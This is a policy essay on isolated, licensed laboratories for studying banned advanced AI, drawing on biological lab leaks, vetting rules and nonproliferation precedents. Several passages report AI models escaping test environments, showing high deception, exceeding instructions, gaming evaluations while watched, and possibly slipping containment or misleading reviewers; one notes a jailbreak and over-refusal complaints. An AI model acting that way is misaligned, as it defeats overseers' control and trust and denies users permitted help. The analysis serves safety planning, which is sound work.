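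Under a ban these costs would be easier to accept, because a licensed laboratory would have no lawful competitor. Governments would also save by having to secure only a few sites, though much of that saving would disappear if each country insisted on its own laboratory.

### When the system is the attacker

RAND's levels concern the theft of weights by people. Thiergart and colleagues also treat a misaligned model as a kind of insider that might sabotage research or copy itself out. They think defences against states would also help greatly against such a model, but their first draft has no measures designed specifically for it. That is a large omission for a laboratory meant to study systems that may be misaligned.

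*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) confirms that the company's models acted beyond the limits of their test environments in the escape of July 2026. OpenAI has since promised more isolated test environments, less internet access and tighter control over weights. The incident is strong evidence against relying on software restrictions alone, but weak evidence against a site with a true air gap, because the tests took place on a company's ordinary research computers.

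Two months later OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to release the model in October, but researchers raised concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI confirmed the decision on 28 September. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception. The model was also willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

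The Astra case differs from the July incident because none of these reports describes an escape, and the company found the problem before any customer used the model. OpenAI deserves credit for that, although outsiders have to take its word for how serious the behaviour was. A shelved model still exists, even though the public cannot use it. Jain herself said that development has to be safe inside the company as well as after release.

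Researchers at a licensed laboratory would want to study a model like Astra. They should assume that such an agent may ignore the boundaries of its task, so they should disconnect any tool it must not use instead of relying on instructions. For instance, an agent that is supposed to read a database should work with a copy on equipment that cannot change the original. If the agent then exceeds its instructions, the researchers can learn from what it did without any harm to the original database.

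### Isolation against realism

An agent is safest with no network, no tools and nobody to talk to, but researchers can learn little from it about how an agent behaves in the world. For example, they may learn that it answers questions about bribery correctly, but not whether it would pay a bribe.

Hausenloy and colleagues quote a remark by Anthropic's chief executive that a developer has to release a model to a million people before discovering some of what it can do. They use it to show how unpredictable current models are. It is also a problem for MAGIC, because an isolated laboratory will never have a million users and may miss capabilities that only such wide use would reveal.

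The usual answer is to simulate the outside world, as in the earlier example of an imaginary company's accounts department. The laboratory could bring in a copy of part of the web on a disk, have staff or other AI models play the customers, and keep the simulation running for months.

A capable model may recognise the simulation. The copied web stops on a certain date, and the customers, which are language models, may sound like it. OpenAI found that its models explicitly reason about how their tests are scored. An agent that suspects it is being tested might behave well until it believes the test is over, so months of good conduct in a simulation would be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

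Bad conduct is more informative, though it too can have an innocent explanation. If an agent hides a loss in the accounts of a company it believes is fictional, it may be willing to deceive people, or it may be treating the exercise as a game. Researchers could repeat the experiment with real records from a bankrupt firm, which are harder to recognise as a test, and look inside the model for signs that it considers the situation real, but neither check is conclusive.

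Some research needs much less realism. A test of whether a model can write a working computer virus doesn't require the model to believe its surroundings are real, as long as it is trying. A study of how a particular kind of training changes the model's internals doesn't require this either. A laboratory could do this work in nearly complete isolation and save elaborate simulations for studying how a model chooses to behave.

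Some questions will still require contact between an agent and real people. Volunteers inside the building could provide some of this contact without connecting the agent to anything else. A live internet connection would defeat the purpose of the site, because the ban forbids the system everywhere else. The laboratory would therefore have to leave some questions unanswered.

### Whether isolation can hold a system abler than its keepers

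The first argument for isolation is that physical limits apply to an AI however clever it is. It cannot send data through a cable that was never installed, or move a trillion weights through a narrow channel in an afternoon. Its operators choose the hardware and can pause the system at any time. The attacker assumed at SL5 has a state's money, spies and equipment, while an AI in a sealed building has none of these at first.

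The AI, however, starts inside the walls, and the state would spend much of its billion dollars trying to get there. The AI may also know more about computer security than anyone outside, and a laboratory that ran thousands of copies would give it a larger workforce than the 1,000 experts in the draft standard. The building's designers could block only the routes they had thought of, and RAND expects even human attackers to have methods that the defenders have never heard of.

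Isolating the system from people is harder than isolating it from networks, because the laboratory exists to learn from the system and somebody must read what it writes. For example, the system might propose a new method for aligning AI. Reviewers can confirm that the method works on small models, but if the system understands the subject better than they do, they may miss a flaw that appears only in larger ones. They might then approve the method's export even though every lock and alarm is working. Staff also make ordinary mistakes, as the accident records of biology laboratories show.

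If a test finds that a trained model is dangerous, its owner can switch it off and delete it, provided the model is properly isolated. Miotti and Wasil therefore went too far when they wrote in 2023 that no countermeasure existed to neutralise such a model. But this remedy works only if the test detects the danger and the owner acts before the model influences anyone outside.

The argument from physics is persuasive about the theft or escape of weights, but much less so about the system's influence. A laboratory could reduce that influence by letting out very little, perhaps only a number or a yes or no. Keeping every answer in the building would be safer still, but then the outside world would learn nothing from the system. How well isolation can work therefore depends partly on how much the laboratory's researchers want to learn.

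Tests can narrow the uncertainty. At SL4, RAND recommends repeated attempts by people and automated tools to extract the weights. Specialists consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked research on how AI systems might attack their host computers fifth among the most cost-effective priorities. Before a licensed laboratory received any forbidden model, its inspectors could store worthless weights there and have the strongest lawful AI agents try to extract them. If the agents failed, that would be good evidence that the laboratory was secure against systems of similar ability, but weaker evidence that it was secure against much stronger ones. A cautious regulator would therefore let the laboratory move to more capable models only in small steps, and would repeat the test at each step with the most capable system already known to be containable.

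## What escapes from high-containment biology laboratories show

Nobody has run a licensed AI laboratory, so there is no record of how often they fail. But biologists have run high-containment laboratories for decades, and dangerous organisms have escaped many times. Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, count 70 recorded leaks between 1901 and 2024. People in the wider community caught the disease in 56 of them, and 29 caused deaths.

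### Smallpox in Birmingham, 1978

Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, fell ill on 11 August 1978. She often worked in a darkroom above a laboratory that studied smallpox. Her spots at first looked like a harmless rash, and nine days passed before a hospital consultant recognised the disease. She died on 11 September, the last person known to have died of smallpox. Her mother caught a mild case. Health officials quarantined or vaccinated hundreds of contacts, and nobody else fell ill.

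How the virus reached Parker remains unknown. *Report of the Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox* (Shooter, 1980), from an official inquiry, traced her infection to a strain the laboratory had handled in late July and identified a service duct as the most likely route. Expert witnesses later showed that this route was highly improbable, and a court acquitted the university.

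The inquiry's findings about oversight are more useful for a licensed laboratory. British advisers had inspected the site twice and recommended that the smallpox work continue, although the facilities fell far short of what the law required. WHO inspectors found the building below their standards but asked for only a few changes in procedure. The head of the laboratory told the WHO that the volume of work had declined since 1973, but it had risen substantially because he was trying to finish before the laboratory closed. AI researchers whose licence was about to expire would have the same reason to hurry.

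### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk, 1979

In April 1979, somebody at a Soviet military plant in a secret weapons programme removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent, and nobody replaced it. The machines then ran for several hours and blew anthrax spores over part of the city of Sverdlovsk. Workers had already complained about clogged filters and neglected maintenance. Soviet reports listed 96 cases and 66 deaths, but the toll is uncertain because the KGB reportedly destroyed most hospital records.

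The outbreak became visible when patients filled the hospitals. Senior officers at the plant knew of the accident but did not tell city officials or the defence ministry in Moscow. The authorities blamed contaminated meat and refused to let independent scientists investigate, and the Russian government admitted the accident only after 13 years. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) showed the cause by mapping the victims. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip that ran from the plant to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died farther along the same line, and the wind had blown in that direction shortly before the outbreak.

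### SARS in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing, 2003–04

After the SARS epidemic of 2003 ended, laboratory workers in three cities caught the virus at work. In Singapore, a graduate student was infected at a level-3 laboratory while handling West Nile virus samples that also contained the SARS virus. The student had too little training, and investigators found poor records and faulty equipment. None of the student's 84 contacts caught the disease.

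In December 2003 a military scientist at a level-4 laboratory in Taipei found a leaking bag of waste. He was in a hurry to travel to a conference, so he didn't disinfect the spill adequately or wear proper protective equipment. He then flew to Singapore. The WHO counted 74 contacts in quarantine, and again nobody else fell ill.

In Beijing the virus spread further. In March 2004 a graduate student at the national virology institute caught SARS, although she did not work with the virus or in the level-3 laboratory. She travelled home by train and infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who infected five more people. The nurse's illness alerted the authorities in April, and they quarantined 747 people.

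Investigators then learned that two other students in the same department had caught SARS in February. One had apparently failed to kill the virus in a sample before taking it to an electron microscope, and the institute had never verified that the solution it used to kill the virus worked. Both students had been in hospital, yet a joint report by the WHO and China left out their cases. If the institute had investigated these cases promptly, it might have prevented the outbreak in March.

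### A pipe, some old vials and expired disinfectant

In August 2007 a cattle farm in Surrey, England, reported foot-and-mouth disease, which Britain had not seen for six years. The strain dated from 1967 and no longer circulated anywhere, but a research institute and a vaccine manufacturer, Merial, both used it at nearby Pirbright. A damaged pipe between Merial's plant and the institute's waste treatment works had leaked contaminated water into the ground. Floodwater and construction vehicles then carried infected mud to farms.

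People at Pirbright knew the drains were damaged but had not repaired them. The two organisations blamed each other. Officials declared the outbreak over too early, and the disease returned in September. Farmers lost 1,578 animals to culling, and Dhawan and colleagues put the total cost at about £200 million.

*Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) describes two American incidents in the summer of 2014 that caused alarm but no illness. In June a procedural error at a CDC laboratory for bioterrorism response may have exposed people to anthrax. In July, during a laboratory move at the NIH campus in Maryland, old vials of smallpox virus turned up in cold storage. The campus was not one of the two repositories authorised to hold the virus, so inspectors would have had little reason to look there. Staff at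 an AI laboratory could just as easily forget a copy of a model on an old drive.

The largest recorded outbreak from a laboratory accident began in July and August 2019 at a factory in Lanzhou, China, that was making a brucellosis vaccine for animals. The factory used expired disinfectant, which failed to kill the bacteria in its waste gas, and the wind carried them to a veterinary research institute and nearby neighbourhoods. The first cases were not discovered until November, at the institute. A year later health officials had found 10,528 cases and reported no deaths.

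### Disputed cases

If the 1977 influenza pandemic began with a laboratory escape, it was the most far-reaching one on record. The H1N1 virus had vanished from people two decades earlier and came back closely resembling strains from 1949 and 1950, as a virus kept frozen since then would. Many samples were also sensitive to temperature, which is typical of the weakened strains used in vaccine research. Chinese and Soviet virologists denied an accident, and other scientists suggested that the virus had survived in an unknown animal host. Dhawan and colleagues treat the pandemic as a laboratory release and say this view has been widely accepted since about 2010. But they do not name a laboratory, and an insufficiently weakened vaccine would also fit much of the evidence.

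The source of a 1995 epidemic of equine encephalitis in Venezuela and Colombia is uncertain too. The epidemic infected at least 100,000 people and killed about 300. The virus matched a strain that local laboratories used in diagnostic tests, which suggested an escape. Closely related viruses then caused outbreaks between 2000 and 2003 far from any such laboratory, so the investigators reconsidered that explanation. The origin of Covid-19 also remains unresolved, and the argument here does not depend on it.

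### The counts and what they miss

Blacksell and colleagues searched journals and news reports from 2000 to 2021 and found 309 infections among people working or studying in laboratories, eight of them fatal. They also found 16 escapes of pathogens, 12 of which reached the outside environment. Procedural errors, such as mishandling a specimen or using the wrong protective equipment, caused 69% of the infections. Half of the infections involved one type of *Salmonella*, often in teaching and hospital laboratories, and only three involved the most dangerous group of pathogens.

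A later search, reported in *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025), covered 2000 to 2024 and found 712 infections. Reviews differ even in what they count as one escape. Blacksell and colleagues list three SARS escapes, one for each city, while the 2026 review counts six, one for each worker infected in a laboratory.

These searches miss infections that nobody published. Blacksell and colleagues found three Canadian infections for the whole period, but *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine incidents that led to infections in those six years alone. *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific* cites a Belgian survey that found 94 infections between 2007 and 2012, more than three times the number Blacksell and colleagues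 found for all of Europe over 22 years. Serious accidents are also more likely to be published in a journal, so the published record probably makes a typical infection look deadlier than it is.

Mandatory reporting gives a fuller picture. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program received 273 reports of releases, nine of losses and none of thefts. None of the releases made anyone ill, partly because a "release" can be as minor as a scratch from an infected animal or a torn glove. Laboratories outside the programme sent 190 of the reports. Many such laboratories test patients' samples and learn what they contain only after handling them. Poor record-keeping caused eight of the nine losses.

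But a mandatory reporting system still misses exposures that staff don't notice or decide to hide, and this one covers only listed organisms. An AI laboratory's incident register would be even less reliable for thefts, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

### The good record of most laboratories

Most high-containment work has caused no known outbreak. Since it began in 2003, the Federal Select Agent Program has recorded no deaths among workers and no illness in the general public from work with listed organisms in the laboratories it regulates. According to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, American laboratories reported 639 releases from 2004 to 2010. Eleven of these reports involved infections, none of which was fatal or spread to another person. Blacksell and colleagues think laboratory infections have probably become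 rarer since the middle of the twentieth century, but they are cautious about this because reporting is patchy.

Some of the worst accidents happened at factories. The plants at Sverdlovsk and Lanzhou made bacteria in bulk, and Merial worked with foot-and-mouth virus in batches of up to 10,000 litres. A research laboratory with a few vials could release much less. Working at a small scale would give an AI laboratory little of this protection, because a thief needs only one copy of a model's weights.

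### How the risk grows with the number of sites

A small yearly risk adds up over many years and many sites. Suppose each of *n* laboratories has the same probability *p* of an escape in any year, and that one laboratory's failure does not affect another's. The chance that a given laboratory gets through a year safely is 1 − *p*. The chance of at least one escape somewhere in *t* years is therefore

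1 − (1 − p)^(nt).

If *p*, the annual chance of an escape from one laboratory, is 0.2%, the chance of at least one escape within 20 years is about 4% for one laboratory (1 − 0.998²⁰) and about 33% for ten (1 − 0.998²⁰⁰).

The 0.2% is only an illustration, but we can roughly check it against the record of biological laboratories in two ways. If the Federal Select Agent Program had overseen 230 institutions every year since 2003, as it did in 2024, the record would cover about 5,000 institution-years without a known outbreak among the public. When there have been no failures, a common statistical rule divides three by the number of trials to get an upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence. Here, that limit is about 0.06% per institution per year.

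The other check uses level-4 laboratories, of which there were 38 worldwide in 2010 and 2011. If the Taipei infection was the only escape from a level-4 laboratory between 2000 and 2021, the rate was 1 ÷ (38 × 22), or about 0.12% per laboratory per year. A rate based on one accident is very uncertain, and the rates from both checks would be too low if other escapes went unnoticed.

| Assumed yearly risk at each site | One site, 20 years | Three sites, 20 years | Ten sites, 20 years |
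|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 1% | 4% | 11% |
| 0.12% | 2% | 7% | 21% |
| 0.2% | 4% | 11% | 33% |
| 1% | 18% | 45% | 87% |

The last row is there because AI agents, unlike pathogens, might try to escape. A laboratory that studied capable agents and held weights that foreign governments wanted to steal could well face a higher risk than any in the biological record.

The formula overstates the danger of adding sites if they share a fixed amount of work, since each would then run fewer experiments. But some of the risk grows with the number of sites, because each has its own pipes, managers and employees who get tired. Sites may also fail together. If ten laboratories relied on the same faulty software, the chance of at least one escape would be lower than the formula gives, but an attacker who found the fault could break into all ten.

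This is a strong argument against letting every treaty member have its own laboratory. It is a weaker argument against having two or three, because a mistaken safety claim that no second laboratory had checked might be more dangerous than the added risk of a leak.

### Lessons for an AI laboratory

In several of these accidents, people handled dangerous material with too little protection because they thought it was harmless. The student in Beijing believed the virus in the sample was dead. American military laboratories made the same mistake when they shipped live anthrax in 2015. In 1955 Cutter Laboratories, a Californian company, sold polio vaccine that had passed the required safety tests but still contained live virus. The vaccine left 164 people severely paralysed and killed ten.

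An AI team could repeat this mistake by moving a weakened model to an ordinary computer when a little more training would restore the dangerous skill. Cutter's regulators could not check every batch themselves and relied on the manufacturer, so a separate team should test the model before anyone moves it.

Experience does not prevent mistakes either. Most of the people in the Canadian incidents were highly educated and had worked with pathogens for years, and the Taipei scientist worked at the highest biosafety level. The best safeguards are therefore those that still work when somebody is in a hurry, such as a physical limit on how fast data can leave the building.

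Maintenance deserves as much attention as design. Problems with a filter, a drain and a disinfectant caused three of the largest accidents, and people at Sverdlovsk and Pirbright had known about the problems beforehand. The equivalent in an AI laboratory might be an alarm that somebody silenced during an upgrade, or an access list that still includes former employees. A licence should name one person responsible for each safeguard, especially where two organisations share a site.

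Late discovery would probably be a worse problem for AI than for biology. The outbreaks at Birmingham, Beijing, Pirbright and Lanzhou were discovered because people or animals outside the laboratory fell ill. The theft of model weights would produce no such sign, so a laboratory would have to rely on its own monitoring and on staff willing to report their mistakes. OpenAI reportedly took nearly two weeks to notice agents that were active on the internet, and a thief who ran a stolen model in private might never be detected.

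Biologists can also do more after an escape than AI researchers can. Quarantine ended the Beijing outbreak, vaccination helped in Birmingham, and culling stopped foot-and-mouth disease in Surrey. An outbreak can even end without intervention when the germ runs out of people to infect. Model weights do not degrade with time, and if officials seized nine copies out of ten, the owner of the tenth could make more. A yearly risk of escape that is acceptable for a treatable disease may therefore be far too high for a model that nobody can recall.

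## Who would be admitted and who would decide

A licensed laboratory would need approval for the project and for each person involved before an experiment could begin. The project would need its own review because even a reliable scientist may propose a reckless experiment. Staff would need vetting even when the experiment is sensible, because they could sell the model's weights.

### Vetting people

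American biologists who want to work with listed pathogens already go through a check of this kind. Their institution registers first. Its Responsible Official, the employee who answers to the government for the work, then requests approval for each person who needs access. The applicant sends fingerprints and a form to the FBI, which searches its records for anything on a fixed list of disqualifications. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*, these include a conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, illegal drug use, a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces, and citizenship of a country that the US government considers a sponsor of terrorism, unless the applicant is a permanent resident. Approval lasts at most three years. Anyone refused has 180 days to appeal but stays barred in the meantime.

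For the most dangerous pathogens, the institution must also judge whether the person is suitable. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* describes the insiders it should worry about: an infiltrator posing as a researcher, an employee being coerced, and an employee who becomes a risk after a personal crisis. The institution can check references and work history and interview the applicant. It must then give staff a way to report worrying behaviour, including their own. The Federal Select Agent Program leaves the final decision to the institution's Responsible Official, so the government can bar a person but does not require the institution to admit anyone.

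The legal definition of access to pathogens would suit an AI laboratory well. *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines people as having access if they could get hold of a pathogen, even if they never touch it. Under this definition, an AI laboratory would have to vet the technician who maintains its storage drives. Cleaners and repair crews can enter a biological laboratory without vetting if an approved escort stays with them. Escorts would be less useful in an AI laboratory because a visitor could plug a small device into a computer unnoticed. Staff should therefore lock the model weights away before a repair begins.

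The American rules on nationality would not work in an international laboratory. They let officials refuse anyone they reasonably suspect of acting for a foreign power, but foreign governments would nominate many of the scientists in a shared laboratory. Each state would probably vet its own citizens and let the other states object. A government could then vouch for its own spy, so the laboratory would have to rely more on two-person rules than on background checks.

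Hausenloy and colleagues would add "lifestyle monitoring" to the background checks at MAGIC and restrict scientists to separate parts of the research. They cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which they say looks at nuclear scientists' finances, psychological fitness and personal connections. MAGIC's scientists would sign non-disclosure agreements backed by the threat of prison, and non-compete clauses barring them from similar AI projects after they leave. The non-compete clause makes little sense under a ban. The law would already forbid the most similar projects, so the clause would mostly keep people out of lawful jobs, and they would still know what they had learned at MAGIC. Good scientists might well refuse to join on those terms.

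### How many people could qualify

Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They counted 2,708 contributors named in publications about six leading models, then allowed for companies such as Anthropic that publish too little to count. They think the people critical to building the most advanced models probably number in the hundreds. The head of Amazon's AGI laboratory said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge amount of computing power to build such a model. By comparison, about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences.

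These estimates were meant to show that a treaty could keep track of the important researchers, but they also matter for recruitment. A laboratory with 200 scientists would need only 4% of the 5,000. It would struggle to recruit all 200 from the critical few hundred, and probably shouldn't try. Someone who can build a leading model is not necessarily good at finding out why it behaves deceptively, and many people who are good at this may be among the 70,000 and have never worked for a leading company.

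### Approving projects

The International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) is a precedent for several governments approving research together. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed in 1992 to set it up in Moscow to pay former Soviet weapons scientists for peaceful work. GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, describes the selection process in *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001). The scientists' own government first had to approve a proposal, then each funder reviewed it, and the centre's governing board made the formal decision.

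The American review had separate stages for foreign policy, scientific merit and possible military use. Officials turned down a rocket that could launch several satellites at once because the same technology could also launch several warheads. An AI laboratory would need similarly suspicious reviewers, who might ask, for example, whether a method for making an agent more honest would also make it better at long tasks.

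The first approval was the weak point. Four biological weapons institutes under the Russian defence ministry never submitted a proposal, so the Americans could not reach their scientists. A host government with this power over an AI laboratory could hide its most sensitive teams.

An AI laboratory could let a scientific committee, member states by vote, or any body whose approvals the United States and China can veto decide whom to admit.

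| Who decides | Outsiders | Small countries | Critics of the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific committee | Can apply on merit, but may be unknown to the reviewers | No formal say, though their scientists can serve | Depend on who appoints the committee |
| Vote of states | Probably need a government to sponsor them | Strongest position if each has one vote | Need a government to take their side |
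| US and Chinese veto | Need both powers to tolerate them | Can advise but not decide | Either power can block an awkward study |

A committee of specialists would understand the experiments best, but its members would come from a field that benefits from approving them. If states decided instead, they would be tempted to trade votes. Even at the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), where the funders decided jointly, the United States sometimes backed scientifically weak projects because it wanted contact with the institutes involved. Small countries had little say there. In 2000, Armenia held one rotating seat on behalf of itself and four other countries.

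The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives the vetoes to the United States and China, but every party would have a representative in the division that decides which research to prohibit. Small countries could therefore have more influence over the general rules than over any particular decision. A veto makes refusal more likely, which is appropriate for an experiment that could let an AI escape but not for an audit that might embarrass one of the two powers. A better arrangement would let a committee judge the science, allow vetoes only on grounds of danger and with written reasons, and reserve some projects for critics, including people who think the laboratory should close.

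### How access to restricted models worked in 2026

Those who control access to commercial models have few published rules to follow. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Fortune (2026) reported that they could use it to find flaws in their own systems and in open-source code.

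In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more places for organisations that met the company's security requirements. A few of the new members were Indian, but the Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* could not identify them. Starting with the people who maintain important software was reasonable, but a private company was deciding who could defend themselves first, and unlike the regulators of pathogens, it had no duty to hear appeals.

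On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to vetted partners only and Fable 5, a version with stricter safeguards, to everyone. *Anthropic's Mythos Safeguards Stoke Fears of a ‘Permanent Underclass’* (Wright, 2026) reports that users soon complained that Fable refused harmless requests. Three days after the release, the Trump administration put export controls on both models, and Anthropic shut them off. Mike Masnick of the technology site Techdirt reports that the cause was a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and that Amazon had told the government about it. Amazon was a Glasswing partner and one of Anthropic's biggest investors.

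The two models became available again on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A notice on the page for Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* mentions restored access to Mythos 5 only for "a set of US organizations", with the US government's approval. Foreign members of a laboratory in the United States could lose access just as suddenly.

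An executive order that same month called for a voluntary framework under which the US government would see top models up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement, but Lawfare describes the result as a licensing system in practice. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026).

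A licensed laboratory could publish its admission rules and the number of people it turned away, while keeping the evidence in each case confidential. Officials sometimes need to act within days, and publishing the details of a jailbreak would help attackers, but neither is a good reason to hide the criteria for access. Anthropic has since moved a little towards general rules. In October it merged Glasswing with another access programme into three tiers, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

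### Former company staff

People who have worked at AI companies know best how leading models behave, but some will own shares in the company whose model they are testing, or hope to work there again. Hausenloy and colleagues would consider conflicts of interest when selecting staff, along with expertise, security and nationality, but they do not say what would disqualify a candidate. Excluding all former company staff would leave the laboratory with few people who had ever trained a large model, which is also dangerous. It would be better to admit them once they have sold their shares, and to keep them away from decisions about their former employer's models.

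The ISTC recruited the people who worried its funders most. American reviewers recommended rejecting teams in which fewer than half the members were senior weapons scientists, but they had to rely on the scientists' governments to tell them who had worked on weapons. In 2007 GAO found that a similar programme at the US Department of Energy had paid many people who claimed no weapons experience. An AI laboratory could check applicants' experience more easily, since many developers publish the names of those who worked on a model.

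### Checking results from outside

Closed access makes some results much harder to check than others. By Anthropic's count, Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious software flaws. A program's owner can confirm a flaw without using the model that found it. Outsiders have a harder time judging the model itself. The Techdirt article, for example, relies on people in the industry, who described Mythos as useful but not magical. If a licensed laboratory reported that a new kind of training had stopped an agent from lying, other scientists would need access to the agent to check the claim.

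Visiting sceptics could do some of this checking. A visitor could design a test before arriving, then watch the staff run it, without needing access to the model's weights. American pathogen regulators will speed up the vetting of "a prominent researcher" for a short visit, but an AI laboratory should offer faster vetting to less famous critics too. Visitors would still depend on the staff to run the right model, so a second laboratory that could repeat the work would be a stronger check.

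### Where excluded researchers might go

If a ban ended the work of several thousand highly skilled people and the laboratory hired 200 of them, some of the rest might continue illegally. The Soviet Union's weapons scientists faced a similar situation after 1991, when many lost their jobs or much of their pay. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, cites a former head of a biological weapons institute who wrote that he had offered his services to the Chinese embassy in March 1992 because he was desperate for work. It also reports that about 300 scientists from the Soviet biological weapons programme emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere. Nobody knows how many went to countries that might want such weapons.

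The International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) paid senior weapons scientists $20 to $22 a day, about five times the average Russian wage. By the end of 2000, American money had supported about 9,700 of them through the ISTC and a sister centre in Ukraine. This was between 12% and 32% of all such scientists, depending on the estimate of their number. In 2000 three-quarters of those supported spent 100 days or fewer on American-funded work. The US General Accounting Office found that the centres had no right to monitor what they did for the rest of the year, when some could carry on with Russian nuclear weapons research.

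PONARS Eurasia's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* pointed out that for years there was little evidence that Western funding made Russian scientists less likely to work for "rogue" states. Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, then published a survey in which about a fifth of Russian scientists said they would consider doing so. The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a talk by Ball, reports that the survey covered more than 600 scientists at 20 institutes. Among those who had received Western grants, 12% said they would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea, compared with 25% of the others.

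This evidence is encouraging but modest. Scientists who won grants may have had better prospects at home anyway, and considering a move is very different from making one. Russia's atomic energy ministry kept the researchers out of its institutes, and the State Department's ISTC programme paid for the survey of its own results.

A licensed laboratory would be far too small to do the ISTC's job. Governments would have to help the other researchers find lawful work, and AI specialists are expensive. Supporting 5,000 people at $300,000 each would cost $1.5 billion a year. The United States appropriated $227 million for the two science centres between 1994 and 2001.

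Scher and colleagues cite the ISTC as a precedent for such incentives. They would also have inspectors interview researchers and monitor the employment of anyone who had worked on restricted topics. An earlier version of the treaty, *Article IX* in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, would also have tracked these researchers' whereabouts. Chip controls would make it hard for most excluded researchers to build a leading model in secret. But Scher and colleagues concede that a few people exploring a new kind of AI might need only ordinary computers, and those people would be the hardest to find.

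Help for displaced researchers would also have to continue through changes of government. Russia eventually pulled out of the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), which moved to Kazakhstan in 2015. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates* links Russia's decision to the declining political influence of its scientists.

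## How knowledge and results leave a restricted programme

Scientists who leave a licensed laboratory take what they have learned with them. Isolation can keep model weights inside the building, but the work also produces code, new methods and experienced people. The laboratory has to release some of this, because nobody outside can use an unreleased discovery about alignment.

### What can leave, from easiest to hardest to stop

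Weights are the easiest thing to hold back because they are so large. In the earlier example, stealing a trillion weights through a channel limited to 400 bytes per second would take 79 years. Ten megabytes of training code would pass through the same channel in about seven hours, and a 4,000-byte description of a new method in ten seconds. Staff could also memorise the description and take it out without using the channel.

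| What leaves | Usual route | What the recipient still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A very large file on a network or drive | Chips to run the model |
| Tacit skill | An experienced person changes employer | Chips, data and months of joint work |
| Code | A small file, or a rewrite from memory | Engineers, chips and data |
| Short algorithmic ideas | A conversation or a page of notes | Engineers to fill in the details, chips and data |
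| Knowledge that something works | An announcement or a rumour | The method itself |

Tacit skill is know-how that people acquire by doing a job and cannot fully write down, such as a feel for when a training run is going wrong. It moves only when someone who has it moves, and passing it on takes long enough that other states might notice. The bottom row of the table is the knowledge that a method works, which one careless remark can permanently reveal.

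A ranking by harm would be different, because thieves with the weights and suitable chips have a finished system they can use without understanding it, while someone who hears a rumour learns only where to look.

### Fuchs, Khan and the value of a design

Hausenloy and colleagues are optimistic about secrecy. They point out that the US military hid the nature of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, from 1942 to 1946, although 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. The military kept the secret from the American public but not from the Soviet Union.

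Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team, moved to the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in August 1944. He worked there on implosion, which sets off a plutonium bomb by squeezing its core, and passed what he knew to a Soviet courier. According to the Nuclear Museum, some experts estimate that his information brought the Soviet bomb forward by one to two years. Physics Today's *Klaus Fuchs* gives a similar figure and adds that the messages exposing him were decrypted in 1949. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb that year.

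Much of what Fuchs handed over was short. The London Review of Books' *Klaus Fuchs* includes his own list of the secrets he passed on at one meeting, which consists mostly of principles and possibilities, with a few dimensions. In the Nuclear Museum's *Manhattan Project Spies*, the historian John Earl Haynes says that the Soviets learned what worked and what didn't, so they could skip the approaches that had failed for the Americans. A list of failed experiments can therefore be valuable to a rival, and an AI laboratory should protect its failures as well as its successes.

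Compartments like those planned for MAGIC limit what a junior employee can betray, but Fuchs was a senior theorist who needed to understand much of the design. Any laboratory has a few people like that, and they are the ones a foreign intelligence service would most like to recruit.

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, was less senior. In the early 1970s he worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of the firms that supplied the parts. Pakistan could enrich uranium to weapons grade by the early to mid-1980s. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

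Libya bought designs and thousands of components but had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its programme in 2003. Pakistan got far more use out of the same designs because it had more engineers and Khan himself.

### Skill that is hard to write down

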